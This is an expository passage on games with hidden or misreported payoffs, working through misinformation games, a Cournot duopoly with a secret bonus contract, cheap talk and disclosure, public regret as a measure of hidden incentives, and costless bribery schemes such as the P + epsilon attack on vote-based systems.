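Players can also cooperate when they hold different private versions of the game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* builds four first-level hypergames from the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving each player a version in which both players care about the other's result, either directly or as part of a joint total. In all four, the players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player believes the other cares too, so both have a reason to expect cooperation, unlike the suspect with the secret reward, who keeps quiet alone.

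### Random errors in the payoffs

Contracts and misread rules change payoffs in a particular direction. *Noisy Games* studies random changes. Each player receives its own copy of a two-by-two payoff table, with an independent, normally distributed error added to every number, including the other player's payoffs. Neither player knows that the copy contains errors.

The paper's measure is *behavioural consistency*, the probability that the errors make no important difference to play. In its main version, every natural misinformed equilibrium must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the actual game. Two equilibria are "close" if each player uses the same actions with positive probability in both, and these probabilities differ by no more than a small tolerance. An inverse version requires every Nash equilibrium of the actual game to have a natural misinformed equilibrium close to it. Varsos and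 colleagues derive formulas for both versions and compare them with simulations of 3,000 random draws at each noise level.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, consistency is near 1 when the noise is slight. It falls to about 14% in the main version and 25% in the inverse version as the noise grows. These limits follow from counting cases. Once the noise swamps the payoffs, every comparison between two actions is a coin toss. A player informs for certain in any of these cases:

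- Informing looks better whatever the other suspect does, which has probability 1/4.
- Informing looks better only against informing, and the other suspect seems certain to inform. This has probability 1/16.
- Informing looks better only against silence, and the other suspect seems certain to keep quiet. This also has probability 1/16.

The total is 3/8 per player, and (3/8)² is about 14%. The inverse version also includes tables with two pure equilibria and a mixed one. These add 1/8 per player, which raises the total to 1/2, and (1/2)² is 25%.

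Modest errors matter well before that limit. With Osborne's payoffs, which are one unit apart, the formula gives a consistency of 83% if the errors have a standard deviation of half a unit, and 48% if it is a full unit. In Matching Pennies, consistency falls faster and ends near zero, because the players' probabilities have to stay very close to one half.

In the simulations, noise made the best total outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma more frequent because the game's only equilibrium is also its worst outcome. A secret reward for silence helped the honest suspect for the same reason. In a game whose equilibrium was already the best outcome, noise could only do harm.

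The figures are harder to interpret when a game has several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different venues. Its consistency is close to zero when the noise is slight, because each person's payoff table then has three equilibria, two pure and one mixed. One person's equilibrium strategy can be combined with the other's in nine ways, most of which match no equilibrium of the actual game. Two people with perfect tables could fail to meet in the same way if each picked an equilibrium independently, so wrong payoffs have little to do with the low consistency. The one-sided profile avoids the problem only by assuming that everyone expects the same public equilibrium.

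### What happens after the surprise

A player who receives an unexpected payoff has a reason to revise its picture of the game. Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, add this step. After each round, all players learn the true payoffs of the profile they have just played. They replace those entries in their own tables, solve their versions again and play another round. Their worked example has two players who each choose X or Y:

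| Player 1's action, player 2's action | Actual payoffs | Player 1's version | Player 2's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| X, Y | 2, 7 | 0, 3 | 2, −2 |
| Y, X | 7, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Y, Y | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 thinks the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and plays Y. The only equilibrium of player 2's version is mixed, so player 2 chooses X or Y with equal probability.

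If player 2 chooses X first, both players enter the true payoffs 7 and 2 for (Y, X). Player 1 still prefers Y. In player 2's corrected table, X is now better than Y whatever player 1 does, so player 2 plays X again and neither player learns anything more. If player 2 chooses Y first, both enter 1 and 1 for (Y, Y). In the new equilibrium, player 2 plays X with probability 1/3, so player 2 eventually plays X and play settles on (Y, X) as before.

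Varsos and colleagues call such a resting point a *stable misinformed equilibrium*. They prove that every finite game has at least one and that the procedure always stops, after at most as many steps as there are action profiles. With infinitely many actions, it may never stop. In their example, action x gives a player a payoff of 1/x, but the player believes it gives 1/x + 1. Each action the player tries yields 1 or less, but the player still expects more than 1 from every untried action. The player therefore tries action 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and gets a lower payoff each time.

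The players can stop while they still misunderstand the game. In the worked example, (Y, X) is an equilibrium of the actual game, but both players are still wrong about the payoffs for the two profiles in which player 1 plays X. Neither knows that (X, X) would give them 6 each. In other games, the resting point isn't even an equilibrium. For example, a player who believes that an action pays nothing when it actually pays 2 may settle for one that pays 1 and never find out.

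The procedure also requires every player to learn the others' true payoffs, which a secret contract prevents. From a price of 1/3, firm 2 can work out that firm 1 produced 5/12 and made only 0.05208 in the open market. But firm 2 can't infer the bonus from the price, so it can't correct firm 1's payoff in its table. It has to judge whether firm 1 made a mistake or had an undisclosed reason for producing that amount.

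## Finding the outcome when the other players suspect or know

After a round in which the price was 1/3 instead of 1/2, firm 2 has reason to doubt firm 1's announcement. If it suspects a secret contract, it should produce less than 1/4. If firm 1 expects this, it should produce more than 5/12, so firm 2 has to consider whether firm 1 expects to be suspected, and so on. Harsanyi blamed this endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs for the slow progress of the theory of games with unknown payoffs.

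Harsanyi solved this by treating the uncertainty as a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a *type* for each player, which fixes the player's payoff function and what it believes about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds, so they all know the rules of the game. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither firm knows its rival's costs or how much its rival knows about the firm's own costs. Two random events settle the firms' costs and finances, and two more settle what each firm learns about its rival.

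A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* of such a game assigns an action to every type of every player. Each type's action must maximize that type's expected payoff, given the odds of the other players' types and the actions those types take.

### A rival that suspects a contract

Suppose firm 1 has the bonus contract with probability p. Firm 1 knows whether it has the contract, firm 2 knows only p, and firm 1 knows this. Firm 1 then has two types. As before, its best response is (3/2 − q2)/3 with the bonus and (1 − q2)/3 without it.

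Firm 2's expected profit depends only on firm 1's average output, which is (1 + p/2 − q2)/3. Firm 2's best response is a third of 1 minus this average:

q2 = [1 − (1 + p/2 − q2)/3]/3

Multiplying by 9 gives 9q2 = 2 − p/2 + q2, so

q2 = 1/4 − p/16

Firm 1 therefore produces 5/12 + p/48 with the bonus and 1/4 + p/48 without it. When either type plays its best response, its private payoff is 3/2 times the square of its output.

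| p | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's output with the bonus | Firm 1's output without it | Firm 1's private payoff with the bonus | Firm 1's private payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 0.260 | 0.094 |
| 1/2 | 7/32 | 41/96 | 25/96 | 0.274 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 7/16 | 13/48 | 0.287 | 0.110 |

With p = 0, a firm 1 that has the bonus faces a rival that suspects nothing, and the outcome is the one-sided profile. No lottery with known odds can produce this case, because a lottery that never awards the bonus cannot have given it to firm 1. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* calls a game "consistent" if all the players' beliefs can come from one underlying probability distribution, and "inconsistent" otherwise. A secret that the rival considers impossible makes the game inconsistent.

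The duopoly has only one equilibrium for each p, so we need not ask which one the firms expect. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, prove this for a broad class of quantity duopolies in which firms have private costs. A bonus of half a unit of money per unit of output affects a firm's choices in the same way as an equal cut in its unit cost, so research on private costs applies to secret contracts of this kind.

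### When the rival knows

When firm 1 has the bonus, it makes 0.287 if firm 2 is certain of the bonus and 0.260 if firm 2 suspects nothing. Firm 1 is therefore better off if firm 2 knows, because firm 2 then expects it to expand and cuts its own output from 1/4 to 3/16. This raises the price at any given output of firm 1.

Firm 2 gains little from knowing firm 1's actual objective. Its profit is 0.0521 when it suspects nothing and 0.0527 when both firms know that it knows. It could make 0.0567 if it found out without firm 1 noticing, but most of that gain disappears once firm 1 expects firm 2 to cut its output and produces more itself.

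Firm 1 would also gain from a policy of letting firm 2 inspect its contracts every round, adopted before firm 1 knows whether it will have the bonus. If p is 1/2, firm 1's average private payoff is 0.190 with inspection and 0.188 without. Its average output is the same in both cases, but with inspection the two possible outputs, 7/16 and 1/4, are further apart. Since the payoff rises with the square of output, the wider spread raises the average payoff. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, uses the same reasoning to explain disclosure by firms with private costs. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, finds that sharing cost information is a dominant strategy in a quantity duopoly.

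These results concern a secret that affects only firm 1's payoff. If firm 1 had instead learned that customers in the open market would pay more, telling firm 2 would encourage it to expand. Gal-Or reports that when firms compete on quantity and are uncertain about common demand, concealment is the dominant strategy.

### Why saying so proves nothing

Firm 1 gains when firm 2 knows about the bonus, but it can't inform firm 2 just by saying so, because a firm without the bonus would gain from the same claim. If firm 2 believed the claim and cut its output to 3/16, a firm 1 without the bonus would produce 13/48 and make 0.110 instead of 0.094. Both types would therefore claim to have the bonus, so firm 2 has no reason to change its estimate of p.

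The argument applies to any set of messages. Let A be 3/2 for a firm with the bonus and 1 for a firm without it. Against an output of q2, firm 1's best private payoff is (A − q2)²/6, which rises as q2 falls, so each type sends whichever message leads firm 2 to produce least. All the messages that firm 1 actually sends must therefore lead to the same q2. Since q2 depends only on firm 2's revised estimate of p, these messages must all leave firm 2 with the same estimate, which can only be the original p.

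Goltsman and Pavlov credit Ziv with this result for two firms with linear demand and constant unit costs, where both firms can make claims. Goltsman and Pavlov extend it to other demand and cost functions and to any fixed number of rounds of talk. They needed a new proof because in some games messages can carry information even when all types rank the listener's actions in the same order.

Goltsman and Pavlov also find exceptions. A firm whose costs are too high for it to produce in any case has no reason to lie about them, so an announcement can separate it from firms that will produce. Talk can also be informative if demand is nonlinear in a way that makes firms care about the variance of the rival's output as well as its average. Neither exception applies to the duopoly here, because both types of firm 1 always produce and demand is linear.

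A neutral mediator can sometimes get players to report honestly. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, each of two firms privately has a unit cost of either 0 or 2 and reports it to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report the high cost. A high-cost firm that falsely reports a low cost makes its rival produce less on average, but it no longer learns what the rival will do. If each firm can produce at most 0.9 units, a high-cost firm does better by reporting honestly when its rival has a low cost with probability at least about 0.63. This scheme would not work unchanged in the present duopoly, because firm 2 has no private information for the mediator to withhold.

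The outcome changes if players can prove their objectives. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions under which players who can make certifiable statements before a game reveal everything. If firm 1 in the duopoly could show firm 2 a binding contract, it would do so whenever it had the bonus. Firm 2 would then infer from silence that there was no contract and produce 1/4. Without the bonus, firm 1 would prefer to leave firm 2 in doubt, but it would have no contract to show.

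This inference requires firm 2 to know that firm 1 could show any contract it had signed. If firm 1 might have signed a confidentiality clause, its silence is weaker evidence. Darrough makes a similar point about firms that may not have received private information. When such a firm discloses nothing, its rival has to allow that the firm may have had nothing to disclose.

### When firms compete on price

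Firm 1 benefits from firm 2's knowledge because firm 2 produces less when it expects firm 1 to produce more. Economists call choices with this property *strategic substitutes*. Prices are usually *strategic complements*, meaning that a firm charges less when it expects its rival to charge less. In that case, firm 1 is worse off if firm 2 learns of the secret contract.

Two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no production costs. They set prices r1 and r2, and firm 1 sells 1 − r1 + r2/2 units. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. If both firms maximise market profit, each one's best price is 1/2 plus a quarter of the other's price, and both charge 2/3.

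A secret bonus of half a unit of money for each unit sold changes firm 1's payoff to

(r1 + 1/2)(1 − r1 + r2/2)

The derivative with respect to r1 is 1/2 − 2r1 + r2/2, so firm 1's best price falls to 1/4 + r2/4. If firm 2 suspects nothing, it keeps charging 2/3 and firm 1 charges 5/12. If firm 2 knows about the bonus, it expects a low price from firm 1 and lowers its own. The equilibrium prices are 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.6 for firm 2.

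| Firm 1's private payoff | Firm 2 is sure there is no bonus | Firm 2 is sure there is a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, firm 1 has the bonus | 0.2604 | 0.2871 |
| Quantities, firm 1 has no bonus | 0.0938 | 0.1100 |
| Prices, firm 1 has the bonus | 0.8403 | 0.8100 |
| Prices, firm 1 has no bonus | 0.4444 | 0.4225 |

Under price competition, both types of firm 1 do better if firm 2 thinks there is no bonus. Both would deny having a contract, so the denial would be as uninformative as claiming to have one was under quantity competition. Firm 2 also does slightly worse when it knows about the bonus and firm 1 knows that it knows. Its profit falls from 0.3611 to 0.3600 because firm 1 expects firm 2 to charge less and cuts its own price further.

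Proof is also harder to provide under price competition, because the firm without a contract wants to prove that it has none, and no single document can do that. Under quantity competition, the firm that wants to prove something has a contract to show.

Gal-Or finds the same reversal for private costs, with concealment the dominant strategy when a duopoly competes on price. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* (Hornig and Stadler, 2006) extends the result to any number of firms with differentiated products. Both results take costs as given. *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information* (Jiang and Xiong, 2025) lets firms choose their costs by investing, and finds that firms may then disclose their costs even under price competition. Disclosure lets a firm show that it has not invested aggressively in cutting costs, which reduces its rival's incentive to do so and keeps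 prices higher. The reversal is therefore more likely to hold if firm 1 got its contract by chance than if it sought the contract.

### Private payoffs that change every round

Ahuja considered Bayesian games but rejected them because private payoffs "can change arbitrarily per iteration of the game", which leaves no structure for a probability distribution to describe.

Types can change from round to round, since chance can draw new ones before every round. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, analyze an infinitely repeated price game in which each firm has a new private cost every period. The draws can also be correlated over time. Athey and Bagwell (2008), in *Supplement to “Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks”*, describe a general method for such cases and extend their model to quantity competition.

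Ahuja's own example fits this framework. Suppose the hidden market visits each firm in a quarter of the rounds and neither in the remaining half. A firm that has a visit knows that its rival has none. A firm without one reasons that its rival has a visit with probability 1/3, since this is so in one quarter of the rounds out of the three quarters in which its own contract is idle. Let qB be the output of a firm with a visit and qN the output of a firm without one:

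qB = (3/2 − qN)/3

qN = (1 − qB/3 − 2qN/3)/3

The solution is qB = 27/64 (about 0.422) and qN = 15/64 (about 0.234). The equilibrium includes the effect of private payoffs changing every round.

To choose its output, firm 2 needs only the expected value, m, of firm 1's secret bonus per unit, not a full list of possible contracts. It should produce 1/4 − m/8, provided that no possible bonus is large enough to push either firm to the end of its range. Harsanyi's probabilities are subjective, so firm 2 can always form some estimate of m.

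Ahuja's objection is stronger as a question about evidence, because a subjective probability can be coherent and still have no basis. When payoffs stay the same, a poor initial estimate may do little lasting damage. *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2015) studies quantity competitors with fixed private costs who see only a noisy market price. Their play eventually converges to the outcome that would result if everyone knew the costs. But if private payoffs change without any pattern, firm 2 can learn nothing about the next round from past ones, and neither firm can defend any particular value of p.

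### Predictions that need no probabilities

We can still work out what the firms might do. *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) proposes a method that uses only what each player considers possible. For each type, the method removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' types and remaining actions, then repeats the process with the actions that are left.

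Suppose firm 2 knows only that firm 1 either has the half-unit bonus or has none. The deduction that narrowed each firm's output to 1/4 in the public game now leaves a range. Firm 1 never has a reason to produce more than 1/2, its best output with the bonus against a rival that produces nothing, so firm 2 produces at least 1/6. Repeating the argument brings these limits to 7/16 for firm 1 and 3/16 for firm 2. The same reasoning from the other side shows that firm 2 produces at most 1/4. The possible outputs are:

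- between 3/16 and 1/4 for firm 2
- between 5/12 and 7/16 for firm 1 with the bonus
- between 1/4 and 13/48 for firm 1 without it

These are the ranges covered by the earlier formulas as p goes from 0 to 1. They also cover mistaken beliefs, as in the misinformation game, where firm 1 produced 7/16 and firm 2 produced 1/4. Firm 1's two ranges do not overlap, so its output shows whether it has the bonus, whatever the firms believe.

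The ranges are narrow because each firm changes its output by only a third of any change it expects in the other's. If firms reacted more strongly, the method might rule out nothing. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a player adjusts its action by a fixed fraction of the total gap between the others' actions and their types. Each type has only one possible action if that fraction times the number of other players is below 1, but every action remains possible if the product is above 1.

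The method also depends on which private payoffs firm 2 considers possible. If firm 2 cannot rule out a bonus of 2 per unit, it may expect firm 1 to produce 1, which would drive the price to zero even if firm 2 produced nothing. Firm 2's possible outputs then range from 0 to 1/4. If private payoffs were arbitrary in Ahuja's sense, with no limit on their size, we could predict very little without probabilities.

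An analyst may know the odds of the bonus but not how much firm 2 has found out. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) look for predictions that hold for every possible information structure, given a common prior distribution over payoffs. For a class of games with linear best responses, they show that the average action is the same in all the resulting equilibria. The duopoly also has this property. With p = 1/2, firm 2's average output is 7/32 whether it knows only the odds or always learns the truth and produces either 1/4 or 3/16 accordingly.

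A stricter solution concept is the *belief-free equilibrium*, which *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) defines for repeated games. Each player's strategy must remain a best reply after every history, whatever the other player's type, so the players need not agree on any odds or update their beliefs correctly. A single round of the duopoly has no such equilibrium, because firm 2 would need one output that was best both against a firm with the bonus and against a firm without it.

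Repeating a game can make possible an equilibrium that holds for all beliefs, called a belief-free equilibrium. Hörner and Lovo describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which only one player knows which of two actions means "cooperate". Played once, the game has no belief-free equilibrium. Played repeatedly by patient players, it has many, because strategies can depend on what the informed player's earlier moves have revealed. Some games have none even when repeated, but Hörner and Lovo report that they exist for Cournot games and for Bertrand games, in which firms set prices. Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, extend the analysis to more players. They note that in two-player games, such equilibria were already known to exist if each player knows its own payoff and one of them knows everything, as firm 1 does here.

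In both papers, however, chance draws the types once, before the first round, so neither covers a contract that comes and goes. Hörner and colleagues describe a related approach by Miller, which requires robustness within each period but lets players use their beliefs to evaluate the future. *Robust Collusion with Private Information* (Miller 2012) finds that when cartel members have private costs, equilibria that survive irrelevant disturbances to their information generally cannot come close to full efficiency, and the best robust arrangement may include price wars.

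## Measuring the gap as an incentive to deviate

When firm 1 produces 5/12 instead of 1/4, the hidden buyer pays it 5/24. The buyer would have paid 3/24 if the firm had produced 1/4 as announced, so the full bonus overstates the incentive to deviate. A better measure compares the firm's payoffs from the two outputs under each payoff function.

### Private gain and public regret

Hold the other players' actions fixed at s. Let a be a player's private best response to s and b its public best response. The *private gain* is the extra private payoff from choosing a:

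G = v(a, s) − v(b, s)

*Public regret* is the public payoff that the player gives up by choosing a:

R = u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Neither number can be negative, because a maximises v and b maximises u. Adding them and grouping the terms for each action gives

G + R = [v(a, s) − u(a, s)] − [v(b, s) − u(b, s)] = h(a, s) − h(b, s)

The right-hand side, the *hidden difference*, is how much larger the hidden part is at a than at b. Part of it makes up for the player's lost public payoff, and the rest is private gain. The hidden difference is therefore at least as large as the public regret, which an outsider can calculate from u alone.

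At the one-sided profile, firm 1's public regret and private gain are each 1/24, and they sum to the 1/12 that the deviation adds to its bonus.

The even split is specific to this example, where each of firm 1's payoffs falls by 3/2 times the square of the distance from its peak. The two peaks are 1/6 apart, so moving from either peak to the other lowers the corresponding payoff by the same amount. The split is uneven if firm 1 has to choose whole machines, as in the margin test. There, the second machine reduces its market profit by 0.09375, while a bonus of 0.5 per unit adds 0.125, leaving a private gain of 0.03125. A bonus of 2 per unit raises the private gain to 0.40625, but the public regret is still 0.09375 because it depends on the firm's choice, not the size of its bonus.

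### What an observer can conclude from 1/24

Suppose an observer knows firm 1's public payoff and sees firm 1 produce 5/12 and firm 2 produce 1/4. If firm 1 correctly predicted firm 2's output, it must have expected a hidden reward at least 1/24 larger for producing 5/12 than for producing 1/4. The observer cannot work out the total reward, which here is five times the regret and could be any size if the contract included a flat fee. The observer also cannot tell whether the reward exists or firm 1 only believes it does.

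Knowing the form of the contract would help. If the hidden buyer pays a constant rate per unit, that rate must be 3q1 + q2 − 1 = 1/2 for firm 1's output to be its private best response.

The condition about predicting correctly is needed because a player with no hidden motive can still have public regret. Firm 2 has no secret, but its public regret at the one-sided profile is 1/216 because it expected firm 1 to produce 1/4. Similarly, the loser in Matching Pennies always has public regret once both coins are visible, although neither player is hiding anything. The lower bound holds for regret measured against the player's beliefs when it chose. An observer who uses the actual outcome instead may mistake surprise or bad luck for a hidden motive.

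Public regret is also a poor guide to the harm that a deviation does to others. If firm 1 produces x more than 1/4, its regret is 3x²/2 and firm 2 loses x/4. Both equal 1/24 when x is 1/6. But if firm 1 produces 10% more than announced, it loses 1% of its market profit while firm 2 loses 6.7%. A firm's own profit is almost flat near its best output, whereas its rival's profit falls steadily as the firm produces more.

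### Ahuja's measure μ

Ahuja proposes a number, μ, to describe how far players depart from the announced game, but its definition, calculation and intended use are inconsistent with one another.

Players are in a *μ-Deviation Equilibrium* if the expected value of v − u is at least μ for every player. If this holds for one μ, it also holds for every smaller one. It always holds for μ = 0, because Ahuja requires v to be at least u. But it fails for any positive μ if even one player is honest, since that player's v − u is zero.

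The discussion below treats μ as a quantity to keep small. Players might agree on a constant, μ0, and stop playing when μ exceeds it. A lower bound on v − u cannot serve this purpose, because it does not limit how large v − u can be.

Ahuja's duopoly example gives μ as 0.04167, which is firm 1's public regret, not either version of v − u. At the one-sided profile, v − u is 0.20833 for firm 1 and zero for firm 2.

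Ahuja describes average regret as a lower bound on the expected value of v − u. This is correct as long as v is never below u, because the hidden part at a is then at least as large as the hidden difference, which is at least as large as the regret. Under the contract that also charges a flat fee of 1, v − u is negative at 5/12 while the regret is still 1/24, so regret is a lower bound only on the hidden difference.

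μ is usable if read as public regret, with μ0 as a ceiling on it, because the other players can calculate regret without seeing any contracts. A ceiling on v − u would require them to know v, and it could penalise firm 1 for a harmless flat fee.

This reading of the measure matches the established concept of an *ε-equilibrium*, which *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) defines as a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If every player's public regret is at most μ0, the profile is therefore a μ0-equilibrium of the public game. The one-sided profile is a 1/24-equilibrium, because firm 1's regret is 1/24 and firm 2's is smaller. The outcome when firm 2 knows about the bonus, with outputs of 7/16 and 3/16, is also a 1/24-equilibrium, because firm 1 again produces 1/6 more than its public best response and firm 2 has no regret.

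*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gives a bound for players who know only roughly how large the hidden parts are. If no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, every equilibrium of one is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other. As in the margin test, regret can't exceed the hidden difference, which is at most 2ε.

The bound can be very loose. Firm 1's bonus ranges from 0 to 1/2, so ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1, or 24 times the actual regret. Subtracting a constant 1/4 from the bonus halves ε without changing any choices, but the bound is still 12 times the actual regret.

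### The smallest payment that changes a choice

The lower bound on the hidden difference cannot be improved without more information about the contract. A buyer who wants firm 1 to produce 5/12 could pay it 1/24 for exactly that output and nothing for any other. Firm 1 would then be indifferent between 5/12 and 1/4, and any larger payment would make it strictly prefer 5/12. If the payment were smaller than 1/24, it would still prefer 1/4. The smallest hidden payment that makes an action a best response therefore equals the action's public regret.

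Three contracts lead firm 1 to the same output:

| What the hidden buyer pays | Total payment at 5/12 | Firm 1's private gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit of money for every unit produced | 5/24 | 1/24 |
| Half a unit of money for every unit above 1/4 | 2/24 | 1/24 |
| A fixed sum for producing exactly 5/12 | 1/24 | 0 |

The first contract costs the buyer 3/24 more than the second because it also pays for output that firm 1 would have produced anyway. The third leaves firm 1 no better off than if it had kept to its announcement. An observer who sees only outputs and the price can't tell the three contracts apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the accomplice who promised the first suspect a reward worth 2 for silence also promised more than necessary. Silence lowers that suspect's payoff by 1 when the other informs, so any reward above 1 would have been enough.

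Private gain is also the lowest price at which a firm with a secret contract will go back to acting as it announced. If firm 1 already has the bonus contract, for example, someone who wants it to produce 1/4 must pay it at least 1/24. Public regret is the price of the opposite change, in which an honest firm departs from its announcement.

*The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies an outsider who changes the payoffs themselves as little as possible to make a target profile the only equilibrium. The outsider must choose each new payoff from a fixed list of values. Because the list has a smallest step between values, the outsider can break a tie by raising a payoff one step. Two different values are enough in general games, but zero-sum games require three.

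### Promises that the outsider need not pay

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz work out what an outsider must spend to steer several players at once. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. It must be able to observe the players' actions, and they must trust it to pay. The only assumption about the players' reasoning is that nobody uses a *dominated* action, one that never does better than a particular alternative and sometimes does worse.

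The outsider must make each player's target action dominant. For every combination of the others' actions, the promised payment must therefore cover the player's regret from choosing the target action. But the outsider pays only for the combination that occurs. When every target action is dominant, the players choose the target profile, so promises attached to other combinations cost nothing, however large they are. The outsider pays the sum of the players' regrets at the target profile. These regrets are all zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium, so equilibria are the only profiles the outsider can bring about for free.

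Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two users who each choose a fast or a slow service provider. A user gets 6 alone on the fast one and 4 alone on the slow one. If they share a provider, each gets half of that provider's amount. The outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for user 1 whatever user 2 does, and the slow one is better for user 2 whatever user 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider owes nothing.

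The result extends to continuous games such as the duopoly. To get both firms to produce 1/5, a trade association would have to pay each of them 1/150, which is what a firm would otherwise gain by switching to 4/15.

The outsider must calculate the price from the payoffs that players actually maximise. Based on the announced payoffs, holding both firms at 1/4 should cost nothing, but if firm 1 has the bonus contract, doing so costs 1/24. When the outsider doesn't know the players' types, there may be no promise that works. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, the outsider wants one type of a player to choose U and another type to choose D. The first type will choose U only if the payment for U is at least 7 higher than the payment for D, while the second will choose D only if the payment for D is at least 1 higher than the payment for U. The outsider sees only actions, so it has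 to offer both types the same terms, and no terms meet both conditions.

Players can also make such promises to one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adapts the calculation by removing the paying player's own regret, because that player does not need to pay itself. The payment can benefit the player who makes it. If firm 1 stays at 1/4, it can pay firm 2 slightly more than 1/96 to cut its output from 1/4 to 1/6, which raises firm 1's market profit by 1/48. As with small deviations, firm 2's sacrifice is small compared with the effect on its rival.

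*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies players who learn instead of reasoning about dominance. Over many rounds, a learner's average regret for not having used its best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. In the simplest setting, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The outsider pays 1 to a player who takes the target action when someone else has not, plus a small sum whenever the player takes it. The small sum prevents ties, which learners would have no reason to break in the outsider's favour.

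A fixed total budget isn't enough to steer learners to a target equilibrium. A learner's total regret can grow without limit while its average regret shrinks, so learners can remain in a worse equilibrium until the outsider runs out of money. But Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment per round can fall to zero. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, their upper bounds on the average payment and on the distance from the target both halve each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold.

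### A voting result that a promise can overturn

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a costless promise devised by Andrew Miller. It targets SchellingCoin, a proposed system for establishing facts by vote. Users vote 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward, P. Users who expect others to be truthful therefore have a reason to be truthful too.

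Suppose the statement is false. An attacker promises to pay P + ε, where ε is a small positive amount, to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | P | P + ε, all of it from the attacker |
| Most others vote 1 | 0 | P |

Voting 1 is better in both rows, so everyone votes 1, the false result wins, and the attacker pays nothing. This holds even if every voter is convinced that the attack will fail, because the attacker bears that risk for them.

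When everyone votes truthfully, a voter who switches to 1 gives up P, receives P + ε from the attacker and so privately gains ε. When everyone votes 1, nobody has any public regret, because that is also an equilibrium of the original game, and the hidden part is zero as well. An observer who saw only the final votes would find no sign of an incentive, although the attacker's promise had changed every vote. Public regret can reveal a hidden payment that moves a player away from a best response, but not one that moves all the players from one equilibrium to another.

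The attacker still needs money and credibility. With 101 voters, it must be able to pay 50 of them in case the attack fails. Buterin suggests that it could gain the voters' trust through its reputation, an escrow service or a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pays automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) shows that such programs are feasible by presenting three working bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's own system for agreeing on its records.

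Buterin considers whether voters could make the attacker pay the promised money. If 51% vote truthfully and 49% vote 1, the truth wins and the attacker must pay the 49%. He objects that if voting 1 with some probability is worthwhile, voting 1 for certain is better still. That argument assumes that no single vote decides the result. With 101 voters, a 51 to 50 split in favour of the truth is a Nash equilibrium. If one of the 51 switched, 1 would win and that voter would still get P.

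However, this equilibrium is fragile. If any other voter mistakenly switches their vote, in either direction, each remaining truthful voter would have done better by voting 1. The attacker can also eliminate the equilibrium by adding a tiny payment for every vote of 1, whatever the result.

A stronger defence is to require a deposit from every voter and confiscate more of the losing side's deposits the closer the vote is. The attacker's promise must then exceed the deposit as well as the reward. A successful attack would still be free, but the attacker would have to show that it could pay far more if the attack failed. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has a similar weakness. Miners, who use computing power to extend Bitcoin's record, earned 25 bitcoins at the time for working on the version that prevailed, so an attacker could promise them 25.01 for working on a version that lost. Bitcoin had survived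 anyway, and Buterin suggests that altruism among miners may be part of the reason.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, had already analysed a similar scheme for committees. Three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green land to a developer, and each would lose, say, 10 from the sale. The developer offers each a penny for voting yes, plus 10 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Voting yes is then better for each neighbour whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes. The sale goes through even if it is worth only 1 to the developer and the neighbours lose 30 between them. The offers can be secret, since each neighbour's best vote doesn't depend on what the others have been promised.

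Several changes make the bribery more expensive:

- If the developer can't reward decisive votes differently, it has to compensate two neighbours in full, at a cost of 20. Dal Bó (2007), the published version, identifies this ability as a key condition for free manipulation.
- If voting yes also costs each neighbour 1 in conscience or reputation, whatever the result, three yes votes cost 3. Each neighbour now has a regret of 1 even when the vote isn't decisive.
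- If the sale requires a unanimous vote, every yes vote is decisive. Each neighbour has a regret of 10, and the price is 30.
- If the neighbours can make binding agreements before the developer's offer, they can fine anyone who votes yes and raise the price as high as they like.

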